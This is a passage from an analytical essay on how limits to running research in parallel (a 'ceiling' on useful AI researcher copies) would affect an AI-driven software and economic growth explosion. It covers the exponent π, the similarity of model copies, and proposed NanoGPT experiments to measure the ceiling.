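Over three months, the system worked on projects in more than ten scientific fields and went through thousands of rounds of proposing, coding and checking. This is evidence that many projects can run in parallel, but it is weaker evidence about the ceiling, because the number of rounds doesn't measure how much faster knowledge grows when the number of agents doubles. Separate projects are also easier to run in parallel because the agents on one don't need results from another, whereas recursive self-improvement needs many agents to improve the same software.

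Duplication also occurred. An agent that has read the first hundred papers in a crowded field tends to propose the next natural idea, which may already be in the 101st. Sun and colleagues call this the 101st-paper trap. A thousand copies with the same reading list would presumably all make the same mistake. Sun and colleagues' system keeps a shared record of the literature that every later stage can consult, which is a modest parallelization technology.

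Sun and colleagues also leave the choice of questions to people, since the system doesn't decide which results matter. If that stays true, the number of projects people can supervise is another limit on how much research can run in parallel.

### How fast the ceiling can rise

Trammell notes that raising the ceiling is itself a research problem, subject to the same constraints as any other. This suggests where π might come from. To extend the illustration, suppose that a fixed share of useful research input goes into parallelization technology, that λ is the same there as for software, and that the difficulty exponent is β_P. The idea equation makes A^β grow with cumulative research. P^(β_P) grows with it too, so in the long run the two are proportional, which gives

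π = β/β_P

The condition π > β/λ then becomes λ/β_P > 1, which means the return to research on parallelization technology has to be above 1, just as r for software has to be. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, a π of 0.7 corresponds to a return of 1.12, which is barely enough.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a rule of the same form for the ceiling set by tasks that only people can do. Its central estimate of the capability return is well above 1, so that ceiling probably rises fast enough. But the model keeps λ constant, so it doesn't show whether very large numbers of AI researchers could still work together productively. Parallelization technology would add another return that has to exceed 1, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied it.

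The level of the ceiling matters as well as its growth. Because AI copies share knowledge and results easily, Trammell expects that replacing people with AI could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. In the illustration, suppose the jump leaves the ceiling at ten times the initial research input. At π = 0.7, software then improves about 2,200-fold over three years before the ceiling limits research. By then software is growing ten times as fast as at the start. The explosion comes 1.7 years later, for a total of 4.7 years, compared with 3.3 years without a ceiling and 16.7 years with a ceiling that limits research from the first day.

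Even a ceiling that rises too slowly for an explosion would allow a great deal of progress after such a jump. At π = 0.5, software improves a hundredfold in two and a half years and is growing four times as fast as at the start when it hits the ceiling. Growth then slows, but it takes another seven and a half years to return to its initial rate, and by then software is a hundred million times better. People living through those ten years would find it hard to notice that there was no explosion. Cunningham and colleagues use the term growth spurt for acceleration that sustains itself for a time and then stops because the elasticities change, and they consider it notable even though it is temporary.

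### Copies that think alike

Shared weights make copies of a model easy to coordinate but also similar to each other. If fifty researchers each have an independent 10 percent chance of finding the right approach to a problem, there is a 99.5 percent chance that at least one of them will find it. If fifty copies all make the same guess, the chance stays at 10 percent.

Commenters debated how much this matters under *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post that introduces a paper by Davidson and the post's author. The paper assumes by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power. One commenter objected that a second AI system, unlike a second researcher, doesn't bring different ideas, training and background. The post's author replied with a thought experiment about a talented researcher called Ava. In it, a company that hires more engineers draws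 on a limited pool, so the new ones are on average increasingly worse than Ava. Copies of Ava would be just as good as she is, and could retrain and develop their own ideas.

The commenter accepted that a few copies of Ava would raise output roughly in proportion to their number. But a large company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of her blind spots. The commenter argued that science advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement between different people.

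The reply and the objection can both be right. The reply is about the average ability of researchers, which Ekerdt and Wu found had halved in the United States as research expanded. Copying avoids that loss, so R rises faster than it would through hiring. The objection is about the ceiling, which copying does not raise. Copies therefore look good in small numbers, where ability matters most, and worse in the very large numbers that an explosion needs.

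Trammell's position lies between them. He considers the lack of variety among today's copies a severe limitation, but expects investment in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and continual learning to remove it eventually. Those advances would also be parallelization technology, and their timing matters because a software loop that began soon would start with today's similar copies.

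### Ways around the ceiling

The ceiling limits only the number of researchers. AI could still speed up research without adding more of them, through better judgment, as Trammell notes, or by working faster. In the formula S·N^λ from the section on software, the ceiling applies to the number of copies, N, but not to their speed, S. At λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, growth explodes if more than half of the gains from better software go into speed, even if the number of useful copies never rises. With π at 0.5, a little more than a tenth of the gains is enough.

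Faster thinkers get through planning, coding and discussion sooner, which eases a ceiling caused by coordination, but they gain little if the limit comes from experiments that must run in sequence. Better judgment helps in both cases, because a researcher who picks the right experiment needs fewer rounds.

The ceiling also doesn't apply to goods production, for the same reason that goods production has no parallelization penalty. But it changes the earlier result for an economy in which AI does all of the work. Without a ceiling, output became infinite at a finite date however heavy the penalty, because more machines always made research faster. Once research reaches a ceiling, adding machines no longer speeds it up. Technology still improves, and the number of machines still grows at the rate s·A − δ, so growth keeps accelerating, but output stays finite on every date unless the ceiling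 rises fast enough.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that research could never use more input than it does today. If technology grew by 1.4 percent a year at first, it would double in about 170 years with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, or in about 60 years with λ = 0.2 and β = 0.62. If people save 25 percent of output and the technology level A starts at 0.5, the stock of machines would grow by 12.5 percent a year at first, before depreciation, and by 25 percent a year once technology had doubled. Growth would be much faster than today's from the start, mostly because AI does the work in factories and offices.

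With an economy-wide r of 0.32, a finite-time explosion in this economy requires the ceiling to rise by more than 3.1 percent for each 1 percent improvement in technology. This is less demanding than it sounds, because TFP rises more slowly than research tools such as computer chips improve.

### Measuring the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. His example is NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models, where the task would be to make training more efficient. The results would show the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. π depends on how far that point moves with investment, which could be measured by repeating the test with better coordination tools.

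A larger group's progress slows both because its members duplicate work and because it reaches harder problems sooner. One way to separate these effects is to compare how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same level, since they then face the same difficulties. In the idea equation, N times as many agents reach any given level N^λ times as fast, whatever the value of β. If 10 agents need five days for an improvement that 100 agents make in one day, λ is about 0.7 over that range. If there is a ceiling, adding agents beyond some group size would no longer shorten the time.

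The paper that Trammell's article summarizes, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also proposes a test that needs no agents. Programmers have already found a long series of improvements to NanoGPT training, and applying them separately and in different combinations would show how much of the progress had to come one step at a time. If each improvement works without the others, different people could have found them all at the same time. If some help only once others are in place, researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

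Neither test would settle the value of π for leading AI systems. Experiments on a small training program finish within minutes or hours, while the experiments that matter at AI companies can take weeks and use many more chips. Results from NanoGPT would probably understate the time lost to steps that must be done in sequence, and so make AI research look more parallelizable than it is. They would be more informative about coordination, which depends less on the size of the experiments.
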